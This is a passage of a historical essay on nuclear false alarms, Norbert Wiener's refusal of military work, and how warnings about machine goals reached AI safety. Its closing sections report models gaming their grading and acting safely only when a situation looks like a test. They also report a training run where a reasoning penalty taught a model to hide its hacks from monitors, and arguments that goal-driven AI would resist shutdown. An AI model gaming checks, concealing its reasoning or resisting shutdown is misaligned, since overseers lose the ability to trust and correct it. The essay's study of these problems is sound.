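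The officers knew that intelligence had reported no Soviet preparations for an attack, even though the Berlin crisis was at its height. They also had an estimate that the Soviet Union could only damage the United States and would be destroyed in return. But they believed that the communication lines had too many backups to all fail at once. General Thomas Power, who led the command, ordered the bombers on alert to move to the runways but not to take off.

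The lines began working again after just over four minutes. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, a bomber circling over Thule also contacted the radar station and confirmed it was unharmed. The bombers continued to the runways as a precaution, and after 12½ minutes half the command's bomber force was ready to take off. Power later said he had not alerted the president because he suspected a signal failure, according to a report reprinted in a 1962 New Left Review essay.

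The backup lines all ran together at one point, where the trouble occurred. This design mistake caused the failure and also made it look more like an attack. Suppose that each of two lines is dead 1 time in 1,000. If they are independent, both are dead 1 time in a million. But if they share a relay that fails 1 time in 10,000, both are dead about 100 times as often. Suppose also that the chance of an attack at that moment is 1 in 100,000, and that an attack would certainly cut both lines. An officer who finds both lines dead and believes they are independent will conclude that an attack is ten times as likely as a breakdown. If he knows about the relay, he will conclude the reverse.

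### Safeguards or luck?

Pentagon officials kept the 1961 alarm secret until the spring, partly because they feared people would think an error had brought the country close to war. Fryklund's article gives their side, which was that Power had used his judgment and not simply pushed a button. By their account, if he had sent the bombers off, they would have turned back unless they received a further order. Leaders would have had at least two hours to check for other signs of an attack before the president had to decide.

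The evidence from both false alarms favors this reading. People doubted the machine for good reasons, and several more steps were needed before either alarm could have led to war. But some of this protection depended on the weapons of the time. There was time for two hours of checking because bombers, unlike missiles, fly slowly and can turn back.

Luck may have played a larger part in other incidents. In January 1961 a bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two nuclear bombs fell out. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, five of the six safety devices on one of them failed. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara said that the country had avoided a nuclear explosion "by the slightest margin of chance". The failures may have been connected, because a bomb that falls from a bomber and opens its parachute goes through much of the same sequence as in a real attack, so a single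 fall can trigger several sensors.

On October 28, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile that would land near Tampa, Florida, at 9:02 a.m. They had been running a test tape of a launch from Cuba when a real satellite came over the horizon. Other radars that should have checked the report were not working. The office that normally gave notice of passing satellites had been assigned to other duties because of the crisis, which also gave leaders more reason to believe a warning. NORAD learned that the alarm was false when nothing exploded at the expected time.

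The Union of Concerned Scientists points out that in most incidents only one or two things went wrong, so many of them posed no serious risk by themselves. This supports the view that layers of protection work, but it is less reassuring where one event can defeat several layers at once, as the shared relay did and the fall at Goldsboro may have done. In those cases, counting the remaining safeguards can overstate the margin of safety.

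### Why the incidents do not give a failure rate

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of opportunities to fail, and neither number is available. Sandia Corporation counted 22 accidents involving nuclear weapons between 1950 and September 1961, but no formal reporting system existed before 1958. The essay in New Left Review mentioned 50 known weapons failures. Andrew Bennett, in a much later volume edited by Scouras, identified 13 close calls with accidental or unauthorized detonation. These figures differ partly because the writers were counting different things. Sandia defined an accident in terms of damage, detonation, contamination and public hazard, which would have excluded the false alarms involving the moon and the dead telephone lines.

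Details also change as writers retell the incidents. Fryklund wrote that in 1960 the radar had reported one missile, while the Union of Concerned Scientists says it reported dozens. Wright's *The Moon and Nuclear War* (2015) gives the machine's certainty as 99.9 percent, a figure absent from Ray's history. The Week's *7 close calls in the nuclear age* lists a station in England among those that lost contact in 1961, but Ray says that station began operating in September 1963. The early record of the Goldsboro accident is too brief. Sandia's list of accidents says that one bomb survived after its parachute opened, but does not mention the failed safety devices.

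The number of opportunities for an accident or false alarm is even less certain. Sandia's engineers asked for better records of how often crews moved, serviced or flew with weapons, because a list of accidents could not show which activity was most dangerous. For false alarms, analysts would also need to know how many hours each radar had operated, in what condition, and how tense relations were at the time.

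None of the 22 accidents caused a nuclear explosion, but so few cases cannot show that the risk was low. Even if they had been independent trials with equal risk, the 95 percent upper limit on the chance of an explosion per accident would be nearly 13 percent. In fact, the risk differed between accidents. The bomb in a 1950 crash at Albuquerque had no detonators installed, while the Goldsboro bombs came from an aircraft carrying weapons for possible use. Engineers also changed the equipment after many incidents, so some past failures may no longer be possible, and the new equipment may fail in ways not yet seen. RAND analysts later found that the United States still did not appear to have a consistently used method for assessing the risk of inadvertent nuclear war.

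## Scientists who refused military work after 1945

Iklé and the Sandia engineers accepted that the country would have nuclear weapons and tried to make them safer. A few other scientists decided not to help with weapons at all. The best documented is Norbert Wiener, who announced his refusal thirteen years before *Science* printed his argument about machines and their purposes.

### A request from an aircraft company

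The dispute began when a guided missile researcher at an aircraft company asked Wiener for a copy of an out-of-print paper he had written for the NDRC during the war. Triclot identifies the company as Boeing. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scientists, Politics, and the Bomb* describes the episode as a 1946 Air Force request, but *The Atlantic Monthly*, which published Wiener's answer in January 1947, introduced it as a letter to a scientist at "a great aircraft corporation".

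In his letter *A Scientist Rebels*, Wiener (1947) conceded that he could not keep the paper from the company, because it belonged to a government organization and the researcher was free to request it there. He wrote that he could "only protest pro forma", but was glad the paper was hard to find because this let him raise a serious moral issue. He went further than refusing the request, saying that he did not expect to publish any future work that might do damage "in the hands of irresponsible militarists". He was also drawing the letter to the attention of other scientists so that they could make their own decisions if they received similar requests.

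### The argument of the letter

Scholars had customarily given information to anyone who seriously asked for it. Wiener argued that they had to reconsider this custom after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, because the bombings had shown that providing information is not necessarily innocent and may have the gravest consequences. A scientist who answers such a request is therefore responsible for doing so.

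Wiener then looked to the atomic bomb to predict how governments would use the next weapon. The scientists who built the bomb had given unlimited power to the people they least trusted with it. He thought that spreading information about a weapon made its use practically certain.

Wiener also objected to secrecy. During the war, military agencies restricted what scientists could tell one another, even within a single project. He thought the same rules in peacetime would lead to "the total irresponsibility of the scientist", since people who do not know what their work is for cannot judge whether to do it. He admitted that he was now censoring himself and that this might sound arbitrary, but he would not accept a censorship in which he had no part.

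The weakest step in Wiener's argument is his prediction that governments would always use the weapons they had. This was already untrue in 1947, since both sides in Europe had held large stocks of poison gas during the Second World War and had not used them on the battlefield. Wiener was also wrong to say that guided missiles could only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately and could not protect anyone at home. Boeing had begun work on an antiaircraft missile in 1945, and it later built Bomarc for the same purpose. If the researcher belonged to the 1945 project, he was trying to find a way to shoot down bombers, a problem Wiener had worked on himself.

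The point about responsibility applies to any scientist who knows what a paper is for, even if these claims are wrong or somebody else could supply the paper. It supports refusing to take part, but it cannot show that refusing will prevent any harm.

### The symposium at Harvard

Wiener also withdrew from a computing symposium because the military was helping to pay for it. Later accounts disagree about where it took place. *A Symposium of Large Scale Digital Calculating Machinery*, published in February 1947, places it at Harvard on January 7–10, with the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance as joint sponsor. It does not mention a withdrawal, but Wiener's name appears in neither the program nor the list of registrants.

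The meeting went ahead with 34 speakers and 336 participants. Jay Forrester and Robert Everett, who later helped design SAGE, came from MIT. Julian Bigelow, Wiener's wartime partner, registered as chief engineer at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where John von Neumann was building a computer partly with Army money. Wiener had recommended Bigelow for the job in 1946, as Freeman Dyson recounts in The New York Review of Books. Evidently, Wiener either did not expect his friends to follow the rule he set for himself or had not yet settled on it.

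An appendix by J. H. Curtiss of the National Bureau of Standards shows how much computing depended on the armed services. Of ten digital computers that the government owned, had on loan or had under contract, nine belonged to the Army or Navy. The services also supported seven of the government's eight development projects, including Whirlwind, which was developed at Wiener's university and later became the basis of SAGE.

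Harvard's new laboratory was in much the same position. Blorden's *New Vistas in Post-War Science Research Seen in Debut of Computation Lab* reported that the laboratory's Mark I calculator ran 24 hours a day, 20 for the Navy and four for the university. The Harvard Crimson's *Symposium of Calculator Experts Opens New Computator Laboratory* reported that Rear Admiral C. T. Joy promised in his opening address that all scientists could use naval calculators. But a mathematician who refused all military support had very few large computers to work with. Triclot reports that Wiener left the field largely for this reason and worked on artificial limbs and other aids for disabled people.

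### Replies to Wiener

The physicist Louis Ridenour, an early skeptic about air defense, wrote about military influence on science in *The American Scholar* in 1947. That August, Ridenour and Einstein (1947) discussed it in *Military support of American science, a danger?*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. In an article in the same issue, Wiener called the armed services unfit "almoners", or distributors of charity, for science.

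Ridenour trusted governments more than Wiener did. In a book review two years later, Ridenour (1949) accused the British physicist P. M. S. Blackett of underrating the "honesty and good faith" of the British and American governments "to an absurd degree". Wiener's letter depends on the opposite judgment, since someone who trusts officials to use a weapon responsibly has much less reason to withhold a paper from them.

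Other objections apply even if officials deserve no trust. One is that a single refusal changes nothing. Whether that is true depends on how many other people can do the work. Suppose a project needs 20 specialists. If 200 people are qualified, more than 180 would have to refuse before the project was short of staff. If only 25 are qualified, six refusals are enough. Wiener's wartime paper was already in government files, so his refusal to provide it was close to the first case. His promise about future work could have mattered more, because nobody else could write his future papers.

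Critics could say that scrupulous people who leave a field leave it to the less scrupulous, and Wiener came to accept much of this argument. According to Triclot, he first believed that he could destroy his work or keep it to himself, but later concluded that others would soon reach the same results, perhaps with less concern for the consequences. He therefore decided to tell the public as much as possible about the new machines. In a passage from his autobiography that Dyson quotes in The New York Review of Books, Wiener describes this as a turn from the greatest secrecy to "the greatest publicity".

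This change had a drawback, because publishing a general theory of control helps missile engineers as well as worried citizens, and Wiener could not choose who read it.

A third objection is that elected governments should decide which weapons a country needs, and that a scientist who withholds knowledge puts his own judgment above the voters'. Wiener's concession answers most of this objection, because he withheld only his own help, as any citizen may turn down a job, and did not hide or destroy the government's copy. The objection would be stronger if only he could have supplied the information. Voters also cannot decide on projects they do not know about, and most Americans first heard of the atomic bomb after it had destroyed Hiroshima.

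Wiener had a weaker answer to people who thought weapons research was the lesser evil. *Arms and the Man*, an essay in Dissent on scientists in the Cold War, raises the questions of whether the research might hold off totalitarianism and whether abstaining is only a personal attempt to escape responsibility for war. If the weapons do deter an attack, refusing to build them could lead to deaths. In his letter, Wiener simply denies that missiles offer any protection.

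Fenwick (1947) criticized Wiener from the left in *Pure Science*, a two-part article in the socialist weekly *Labor Action*. Fenwick first called Wiener honest and courageous, but argued in the second part that Wiener's position was inconsistent. Fenwick reasoned that nobody can tell which discoveries will have military uses, so a scientist who wants to withhold dangerous results would have to withhold all of them. Fenwick also asked how anyone could condemn missiles but accept the bombing of whole districts from aircraft, and why it should be moral to kill a conscripted civilian but not his neighbor. He pointed out that scientists, Einstein among them, had proposed the atomic bomb to the government, so they could hardly put all the blame on the military.

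Fenwick thought that research had become too expensive for anyone but big business and the government, and he expected the military to control it as long as the United States was preparing for war with Russia. He therefore called Wiener's refusal "a brave but utopian gesture" and believed that only socialism would remove the causes of war. He offered no evidence for this claim about socialism. In the Soviet Union, which called itself socialist, the state also directed scientists to work on weapons. But he was right that Wiener had no plan for changing who paid for science.

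### Why most scientists went back

After the war, many of the physicists who had built the atomic bomb campaigned against military control of atomic energy and against an arms race. By the spring of 1947 the campaign had failed, according to a history excerpted by the Los Alamos Study Group, a disarmament organization. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, said that after about six months of freedom the scientists' feet "began to itch", and that almost all of them returned to government research because it was "just too exciting".

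Money mattered more than excitement, according to the history excerpted by the Los Alamos Study Group. Universities had expanded their laboratories with military funds during the war and could not easily pay for them afterward. Officers then offered to continue the funding, often for theoretical work with no immediate military use. In October 1946 the physicist Philip Morrison said that the services had at least partly funded half the papers at a recent meeting of the American Physical Society in Berkeley. Some schools got 90 percent of their research money from the Navy.

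Morrison expected the terms of military contracts to become stricter once the armed services wanted results, and said that war would by then have bought science "on the installment plan". He did not blame physicists who accepted them, because they needed reactors and particle accelerators that no university could afford. He thought a physicist would be "more than human to refuse" a good contract.

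Military funding for theoretical research made it hard to say what counted as military work. A physicist with a Navy contract might spend years on a theoretical question and never see a weapon. He could reasonably think he had never refused anything because nobody had asked him for anything objectionable. By the time somebody did ask, his students and equipment might depend on the contract.

Moore (2007), in *Disrupting Science*, reports that federal spending on scientific research and education rose from $50 million in 1939 to nearly $15 billion in 1970, an increase of about 300 times before adjusting for inflation. The Department of Defense provided most federal money for science between 1947 and 1960. *Dissent* argued that if many scientists refused military work, they would have to give up science because there was not enough civilian research to employ them. DuBridge (1955), in *The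 American Scientist*, recalled that university science before 1940 had been respectable, independent and poor. He said it had since "lost most of the poverty", while "the independence is still in the balance."

Fear also discouraged protest. Moore cites the historian Jessica Wang's finding that scientists made up more than half of the people the federal government investigated between 1947 and 1954. A scientist without a security clearance could lose contracts and jobs, and a public stand against military research might attract investigators. But many physical scientists worked on weapons willingly and considered it a patriotic duty, especially after the Soviet atomic test of 1949 and after the Korean War began in 1950.

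### The Society for Social Responsibility in Science

Wiener had refused military work alone, and the Society for Social Responsibility in Science tried to bring together people who felt the same way. The pacifist leader A. J. Muste urged its formation, and Victor Paschkis, an engineer at Columbia University, organized it. The Swarthmore College Peace Collection's *The Quaker Testimony for Peace* describes Paschkis as a Quaker born in Vienna who emigrated from Germany to the United States in 1938. The society's American section began at Haverford, Pennsylvania, in September 1949, according to the Swarthmore College Peace Collection's *Society for Social Responsibility in Science Collected Records*.

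Members of the society refused professional work that they considered "destructive" and looked for constructive uses of their skills. They thought a scientist should decide about his work as any other person decides how to live and, as Moore explains, did not claim that scientists had special moral wisdom. They considered this decision urgent because the military now paid for so much research. The society seldom acted as a group. Its members described their own decisions to one another and hoped that other scientists would reconsider theirs.

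This answered part of Fenwick's criticism, since someone who gives up a job may find it easier with support and advice from people who have done the same. But it gave the society no power over employers, because its members left one at a time, from different laboratories, rather than together like union members who stop a factory. Each member also had to decide which work was destructive, which was difficult for the reason Fenwick had given.

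Einstein joined the society in the summer of 1950, and *Science* published his statement for it that December, according to the bookseller Lynge. Even with his support, it did not become a large movement. Moore concludes that it never became more than a forum for discussion and became less visible as other groups took bolder steps. In 1958, for example, scientists and other citizens in St. Louis formed the Committee for Nuclear Information to tell the public about the health effects of fallout from bomb tests. Its scientists did not have to give up their jobs or take a position on the tests, so it asked much less of people who were already afraid of investigators.

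### Advice against the hydrogen bomb

J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, chaired the General Advisory Committee of the Atomic Energy Commission. In October 1949, two months after the first Soviet atomic test, the commission asked the committee whether the United States should start a crash program to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. All eight members at the meeting advised against the program.

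The committee's objections to the hydrogen bomb were partly practical. Nobody had a design that was sure to work, and making the materials would use reactor capacity that could otherwise produce plutonium for ordinary atomic bombs. The committee wanted more of those bombs, including small ones for the battlefield. It also objected on moral grounds to the hydrogen bomb's unlimited power. Six members, among them Oppenheimer and DuBridge, wrote that it might become "a weapon of genocide" and that the country should never build it. They hoped that American restraint would set an example. The other two, Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, condemned the weapon just as strongly but made their opposition conditional. They wanted the United States to invite other countries to join it in promising not to develop the bomb.

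The advisers had several advantages over Wiener. They had seen the secret evidence, they spoke before the government had decided, and officials had asked for their opinion. They could also oppose one weapon without opposing military research in general. The argument that scrupulous scientists should not leave military work to less scrupulous ones implies that they should have had the most influence in a case like this.

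Some scientists opposed developing the hydrogen bomb, but others, notably Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence, pressed for it, as did members of Congress and military leaders. On January 31, 1950, President Truman announced that work on it would continue. Early in 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a much better design, and Oppenheimer's committee supported its development that June. The United States tested a hydrogen device in November 1952.

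The committee's practical reasons had made its advice more persuasive to officials, but those reasons held only while the technical difficulties remained. The moral objection applied equally to the new design. By then the president had rejected that objection, and the members believed that, as advisers, they should help carry out his decision. Fermi had already worked on the bomb at Los Alamos after Truman's announcement. A member of Paschkis's society would have left once the president made his decision.

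Scientists who advised the government also took risks when they dissented. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance after a hearing in which his opposition to the hydrogen bomb was one of the main issues. Wiener, who had publicly broken with the military, remained a professor at MIT until he retired.

### What refusal achieved

No weapon is known to have been canceled or delayed because of Wiener's refusal, and he may even have undone the refusal himself. In *I Am a Mathematician*, Wiener (1956) mentions that the publishers of *Cybernetics* were at the same time reprinting his wartime treatise on prediction, nicknamed the "yellow peril", which the NDRC had issued in yellow covers. The letter does not name the paper the researcher wanted, but if it was the treatise, Boeing could have bought a copy about two years later.

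The refusal had more effect on Wiener's own life. Dyson, in The New York Review of Books, thinks the letter made Wiener famous at once. But Wiener wrote that *Cybernetics* had turned him into a public figure, and a best-selling book probably reached more people than a letter in a magazine.

Wiener could safely refuse military work because he already had a secure position. According to a recollection in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2017), contracts paid about half of MIT's costs, so the university depended heavily on the kind of money he would not take. A young engineer at an aircraft company had no such protection. His employer could replace him, and he might need a reference from the people whose work he had just condemned. Wiener's case is therefore weak evidence of the usual consequences of refusing.

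The known cases also cannot show how common refusal was. If 1,000 people quietly turned down military work and each had a 1 in 100 chance of leaving a record that a historian would find, historians would know of about ten cases. They would also know of about ten if only 20 people had refused and half of them had left a record. The membership files described in Haverford College Quaker & Special Collections' *Society for Social Responsibility in Science records* help a little, with about 50 applications, lists and approvals from the early 1950s. But people could refuse military work without joining a society, and in those years they had good reason to keep their names off its lists.

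A surviving letter may not give a scientist's real reason for refusing military work. Wiener wrote that he turned down engineering consulting because it exhausted him and because companies cared more about his name than his ideas. A historian who knew only that he had declined such work might attribute his refusal to conscience. A historian could also miss a moral motive, since a person who left a missile laboratory for moral reasons could tell his employer that he wanted to teach. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who left the atomic bomb project at the end of 1944 after learning that Germany had given up its own, agreed not to tell his colleagues why. He did not publish a full account until 1985.

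## Did the warnings about machine goals reach AI safety?

Wiener's refusal to share a wartime paper probably changed little outside his own life. People still quote his later warning about machines and their purposes, especially in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, including by escaping human control. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* says his concerns "have no doubt influenced" those of his successors, but it offers no evidence. Two people can reach the same idea separately, especially if both grew up on the same stories about genies, so it is important to distinguish traceable influence from mere resemblance.

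### What would count as evidence

A citation in one of AI safety's founding texts shows that its writers knew the older work, but not that they got the idea there, since writers often find a good quotation after working out what to say. One check is whether the argument would change without the citation. People who worked in both periods, or institutions that lasted from one to the other, could also have carried an idea forward. If the dates show that a community had discussed an idea for years before its members noticed the older work, they probably did not get the idea from it.

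The institutional link between cybernetics and AI safety is weak. *Generalization Bounds and Stopping Rules for Learning with Adaptively Selected Data* (2025) quotes, in a historical appendix, a 2010 account by Cariani, who wrote that supporters of symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and symbols, controlled national funding by the mid-1960s and "ruthlessly defunded cybernetics research". "Ruthlessly" is a partisan word, but cybernetics did become a niche subject while AI grew.

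The methods of cybernetics fared better than its warnings. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexej Chervonenkis, who helped found the mathematical theory of machine learning, both studied under Alexander Lerner, a leading cybernetics researcher. Neural networks also returned to the center of AI, and *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) calls the present era a "Renaissance of Cybernetics". But an engineer can train a neural network without having heard of Wiener's bottle factory, so the return of the methods is not evidence that the warnings returned too.

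### Wiener's sentence in Stuart Russell's work

The clearest citation is in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a paper from the University of California, Berkeley. It opens with Wiener's sentence on purpose and calls it one of the earliest explanations of what can go wrong when a powerful autonomous system has an incorrect objective. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, also co-wrote the paper.

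Wiener wrote in *Science* of a machine with which "we cannot efficiently interfere", but the Berkeley paper quotes him as writing "we cannot interfere effectively". Popular accounts of AI alignment that use the second wording probably took it from Russell's circle, or from a source both used, rather than from *Science*.

The quotation also leaves out why Wiener thought people might be unable to interfere. In his account, the machine acts so quickly and irrevocably that people lack the data to step in, and its owner finds out too late. *If We Succeed* (Russell 2022) says instead that people may lose control because machines "take preemptive steps" to ensure they achieve their objective. The Berkeley paper therefore passed on Wiener's point about purposes without his point about speed and missing information.

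The equations in the Berkeley paper do not depend on Wiener's sentence. The paper relates its model to three other bodies of work: methods for inferring a person's goals from behavior, research on teaching, and economic models of employers and employees. In his 2022 essay, Russell makes much the same case without Wiener, citing Turing, who expected in 1951 that machines would eventually take control, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He also cites Samuel's checkers program, but only as an early example of machine learning. Wiener's influence on Russell's group was real but limited, since he gave them a memorable statement of the problem but their way of working on it came from elsewhere.

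Anca Dragan, who co-wrote the Berkeley paper, now works on the safety of a leading AI model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and wrote the company's public account of that work with Raluca Ada Popa. The Berkeley paper begins with Wiener, but Dragan's role does not mean that Google's tests come from him. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists Good's 1965 paper and Wiener's 1960 paper one after the other in its references. By then both were recognized as forerunners of the field, but a reference list compiled sixty years later cannot show who influenced it when it began.

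### From Good to Yudkowsky and Bostrom

Good's influence is much easier to trace. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023), a history of research on AI as a threat to humanity's survival, early on quotes Good's argument for an intelligence explosion. It then discusses Vernor Vinge, whose 1993 essay popularized the word "singularity" for a period of incomprehensibly fast progress. Vinge drew heavily on Good and added that the result might be the physical extinction of the human race.

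In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. His "default scenario" was that the first AI able to modify itself would quickly become superintelligent and gain almost absolute physical power over the world. In 2013 he wrote a paper that starts from Good's argument, and Bostrom quoted Good in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

The argument would be very different without Good. Yudkowsky and Bostrom thought people had to solve the control problem before building the first ultraintelligent machine, because the intelligence explosion Good described would leave no time to correct mistakes afterward. Good had mentioned control in a single condition, that the machine be docile enough to explain how to control it, and they made that condition their main subject. Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goal,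 so a machine would not become docile or kind merely by becoming more intelligent.

### Ideas that arrived twice

Bostrom's best-known example is a superintelligent machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns the whole Earth into a paperclip factory and stops anyone from interfering, because interference would mean fewer paperclips. The example closely resembles Wiener's bottle factory, which ruins its owner by making as many bottles as it can, although that factory does nothing to protect itself. Burden describes the paperclip example without tracing it to Wiener.

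There is also some evidence that AI safety writers rediscovered Wiener's warnings independently. In about 2013, a contributor to the online community around Yudkowsky's writings was struck by how much passages from Wiener's 1960 paper overlapped with the community's own discussions, including an essay by Yudkowsky on the dangers of wishes. Yudkowsky had by then been writing about the subject for more than a decade, and the contributor's surprise suggests that the paper was not standard reading there. However, this is only one reader's reaction, and Yudkowsky may have read Wiener without mentioning it.

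Wiener and Russell may have started from the same stories. Wiener used the genie, the sorcerer's apprentice and the monkey's paw, and Russell has compared the problem to the tales of the genie, the apprentice and King Midas. Someone who knows these tales and thinks about powerful machines can arrive at the same warning without help from Wiener.

Wiener had stated the warning more simply in a 1949 essay for *The New York Times*, writing that machines would do what people asked, "not what we ought to ask them to do". According to Freethink, the editor rejected two drafts, and Wiener declined to combine them. The essay therefore could not have influenced the newspaper's readers at the time.

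In 1948 Ashby described a selfish machine that would persuade people to lock its power switches on. Steve Omohundro made a similar argument in 2008, that almost any AI system with a goal would try to preserve itself because it could not achieve the goal if it no longer existed. Burden credits this idea to Omohundro, who seems to have reinvented it. Omohundro's reasoning is better than Ashby's because it explains why a machine with an ordinary goal, such as making paperclips, would protect its power supply.

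### Science fiction, philosophy and economics

A rival view is that AI safety owes more to other fields than to cybernetics. *Historical Roots (1950–2015)*, part of an online book, claims that fiction framed these ideas long before researchers did. Its examples include Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics (1942), the computer HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) and Skynet in *The Terminator* (1984). Of these, only Asimov's laws came before Wiener's and Good's papers, and Good himself advised the director of *2001*. Older fiction does support the claim. Wiener began his 1960 paper with Samuel Butler's predictions, and Russell's 2022 essay also mentions Butler. Fiction therefore influenced both the cyberneticists and the modern field.

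The case for the influence of philosophy and economics is stronger. Russell calls the usual approach to AI the "standard model", in which people set an objective and the machine finds the best way to achieve it. He traces it from Aristotle, who wrote that people deliberate about means and not ends, through Daniel Bernoulli's 18th-century theory of utility to a 1944 book by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They showed that anyone whose preferences are consistent in certain ways can be treated as maximizing the expected value of some quantity. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* also credits philosophy and economics.

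Economists and management scholars also had a version of Wiener's problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite a 1975 article, "On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B", and the theory of how an employer can pay an employee so that both want the same result. They point out that employees have their own desires, while a robot would do the right thing if its designers could write down the correct reward.

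But much of this mathematics came from people close to the Cold War laboratories. Von Neumann advised RAND. Russell traces the study of long sequences of uncertain decisions to Richard Bellman and Lloyd Shapley in the early 1950s. Bellman was then at RAND, and Shapley spent much of his career there. Bellman's equations are now basic to reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The Berkeley paper describes its problem as a Markov game, a type of game Shapley introduced.

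Defense research thus reached AI safety more directly through mathematics than through warnings. The mathematics takes the objective as given, which Russell now considers a mistake for machines in the real world. The rival view is right about where the field got its methods but less convincing about the problem itself, because von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory does not explain how someone could choose the wrong objective.

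### What the modern field added

Wiener wrote that people should make sure a machine's purpose is the one they want, but he did not say how. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a formal answer. Their machine's only aim is to satisfy a person's preferences, which it does not know at first and learns from what the person does.

In one of their examples, a person and a robot make office supplies. The person's reward is

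θ × paperclips + (1 − θ) × staples

where θ is a number between 0 and 1 that only the person knows. She first makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.51, so that she slightly prefers paperclips, and that the robot initially considers every value of θ equally likely. If she makes what she likes best, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.02. The robot concludes that she prefers paperclips and makes 90, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, they are worth 1.00, but the robot can infer that she hardly cares which she gets, so it makes 50 of each, worth 50. By giving up 0.02, she gains 4.1 from the robot.

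The example shows why watching an expert at work is not always the best way for a machine to learn a goal, since the expert may need to act differently to teach it. Wiener's idea that a human translator should train a translating machine is somewhat similar, but he gave no mathematics to show when teaching would help.

Russell also reports that a robot unsure of a person's preferences has no incentive to prevent her from switching it off, and may have an incentive to let her. Suppose the robot is considering an action that has an 80 percent chance of being worth 10 to her and a 20 percent chance of costing her 20. If it acts immediately, the expected value is

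0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4

If the robot waits and she knows whether the action is good, she allows it only if it is. The expected value is then 0.8 × 10, or 8, so the robot does better by waiting. A robot that was certain the action was good would gain nothing by waiting for her decision.

This calculation assumes that she decides correctly and in time. If her decisions are no better than a coin toss, waiting is worth only 2, and the robot does better by ignoring her. The Berkeley quotation left out this part of Wiener's warning. Uncertainty about goals makes a machine more likely to accept correction, but it does not give a bored or badly informed operator the knowledge to correct it.

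Burden describes work by Soares and colleagues, who found that adding a shutdown button to a machine with a fixed goal is surprisingly hard. A machine that places too little value on being shut down will resist it, and one that places too much will try to make people press the button. Valuing shutdown and continued operation equally does not solve the problem either, because the machine then has a reason to take large risks and force a shutdown whenever they turn out badly.

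### Models that game their grading

The cyberneticists had few machines on which to test these warnings, but researchers now have many. They train language models partly by reinforcement learning. A program or another model grades the answers, and training strengthens whatever earns a high grade. A model can sometimes get a high grade without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking.

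IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes four experiments with deliberate loopholes. In one, requests came in different styles, and the models learned to behave safely when the situation looked like a test and unsafely when it looked like real use. More capable models were better at finding shortcuts to high rewards, even as they truly improved. Because the researchers planted the loopholes, the results cannot show how often models would find one in ordinary training.

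*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well. The run was small and was not part of any production model. In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Cheng (2026) quotes further figures from Google's safety report.

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
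| Words associated with hacking in the model's reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with hacking | Rose by 26% |
| Share of hacks the model did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the 26 percent rise reflects an equal rise in hacking, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. The number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. A supervisor who counted suspicious words would have thought the problem was disappearing. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's view that the penalty caused the model to leave hacks unmentioned.

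These results strongly support Wiener's claim about purposes. He had feared that a machine trained on a war game would win on points, and these models did so without doing what their makers wanted. The Google case also fits his comparison with a patient who gets no signals from his own body, because the penalty damaged the information people would have used to notice the hacking. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers "specification gaming, cheating and overreach" in its chapter on loss of control.

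Samuel was partly right. Nothing in these experiments requires a model to have a will, and he could have called reward hacking one of the "subsidiary intentions" that a machine derives from its programmers' rules. Russell agrees with him that the dangerous objectives will be ones "that we ourselves have inserted". A 2026 finding by interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind also supports Samuel. Most of the safety-related properties they studied in Gemini seemed to come from pretraining on large amounts of text and later training on examples, not from reinforcement learning.

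Trouble can come from a model's training text as well as from a badly chosen reward. If a model's habits come from that text, then somebody put them in, in Samuel's sense, and his account of responsibility still holds. But his reassurance fails, because no one can read all the text and predict which habits will result.

The experiments give less support to Wiener's warning about speed. His worst case was a machine that acted irrevocably before anyone could examine what it had learned. Google's researchers found the rise in silent hacking by going back to an existing run, and they had time to study it because it had done no damage. Dragan and Popa also report that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it, although in rare cases it tried to game its grading during training.

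### Jobs, political power and loss of control

Wiener saw loss of control as one danger among several. In *God and Golem, Inc.* he wrote that unemployment caused by automation was "no longer conjectural", and he had long worried about rulers who used machines to control populations. A method for giving machines the right objective prevents neither harm unless someone also decides whose objective it should be.

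Different groups of researchers now study these dangers. Labor economists examine how automation affects jobs and wages, usually without asking whether the machines will obey. Scholars of ethics, law, and the social effects of technology study who gains power from computers, and Wiener is an established figure in their work. In *Norbert Wiener’s Vision*, the computer ethicist Bynum writes about his social and ethical warnings. *The history of digital ethics* (2025) places Wiener beside the physicist C. F. von Weizsäcker, who in 1968 asked how people could be free from "the control of anonymous powers".

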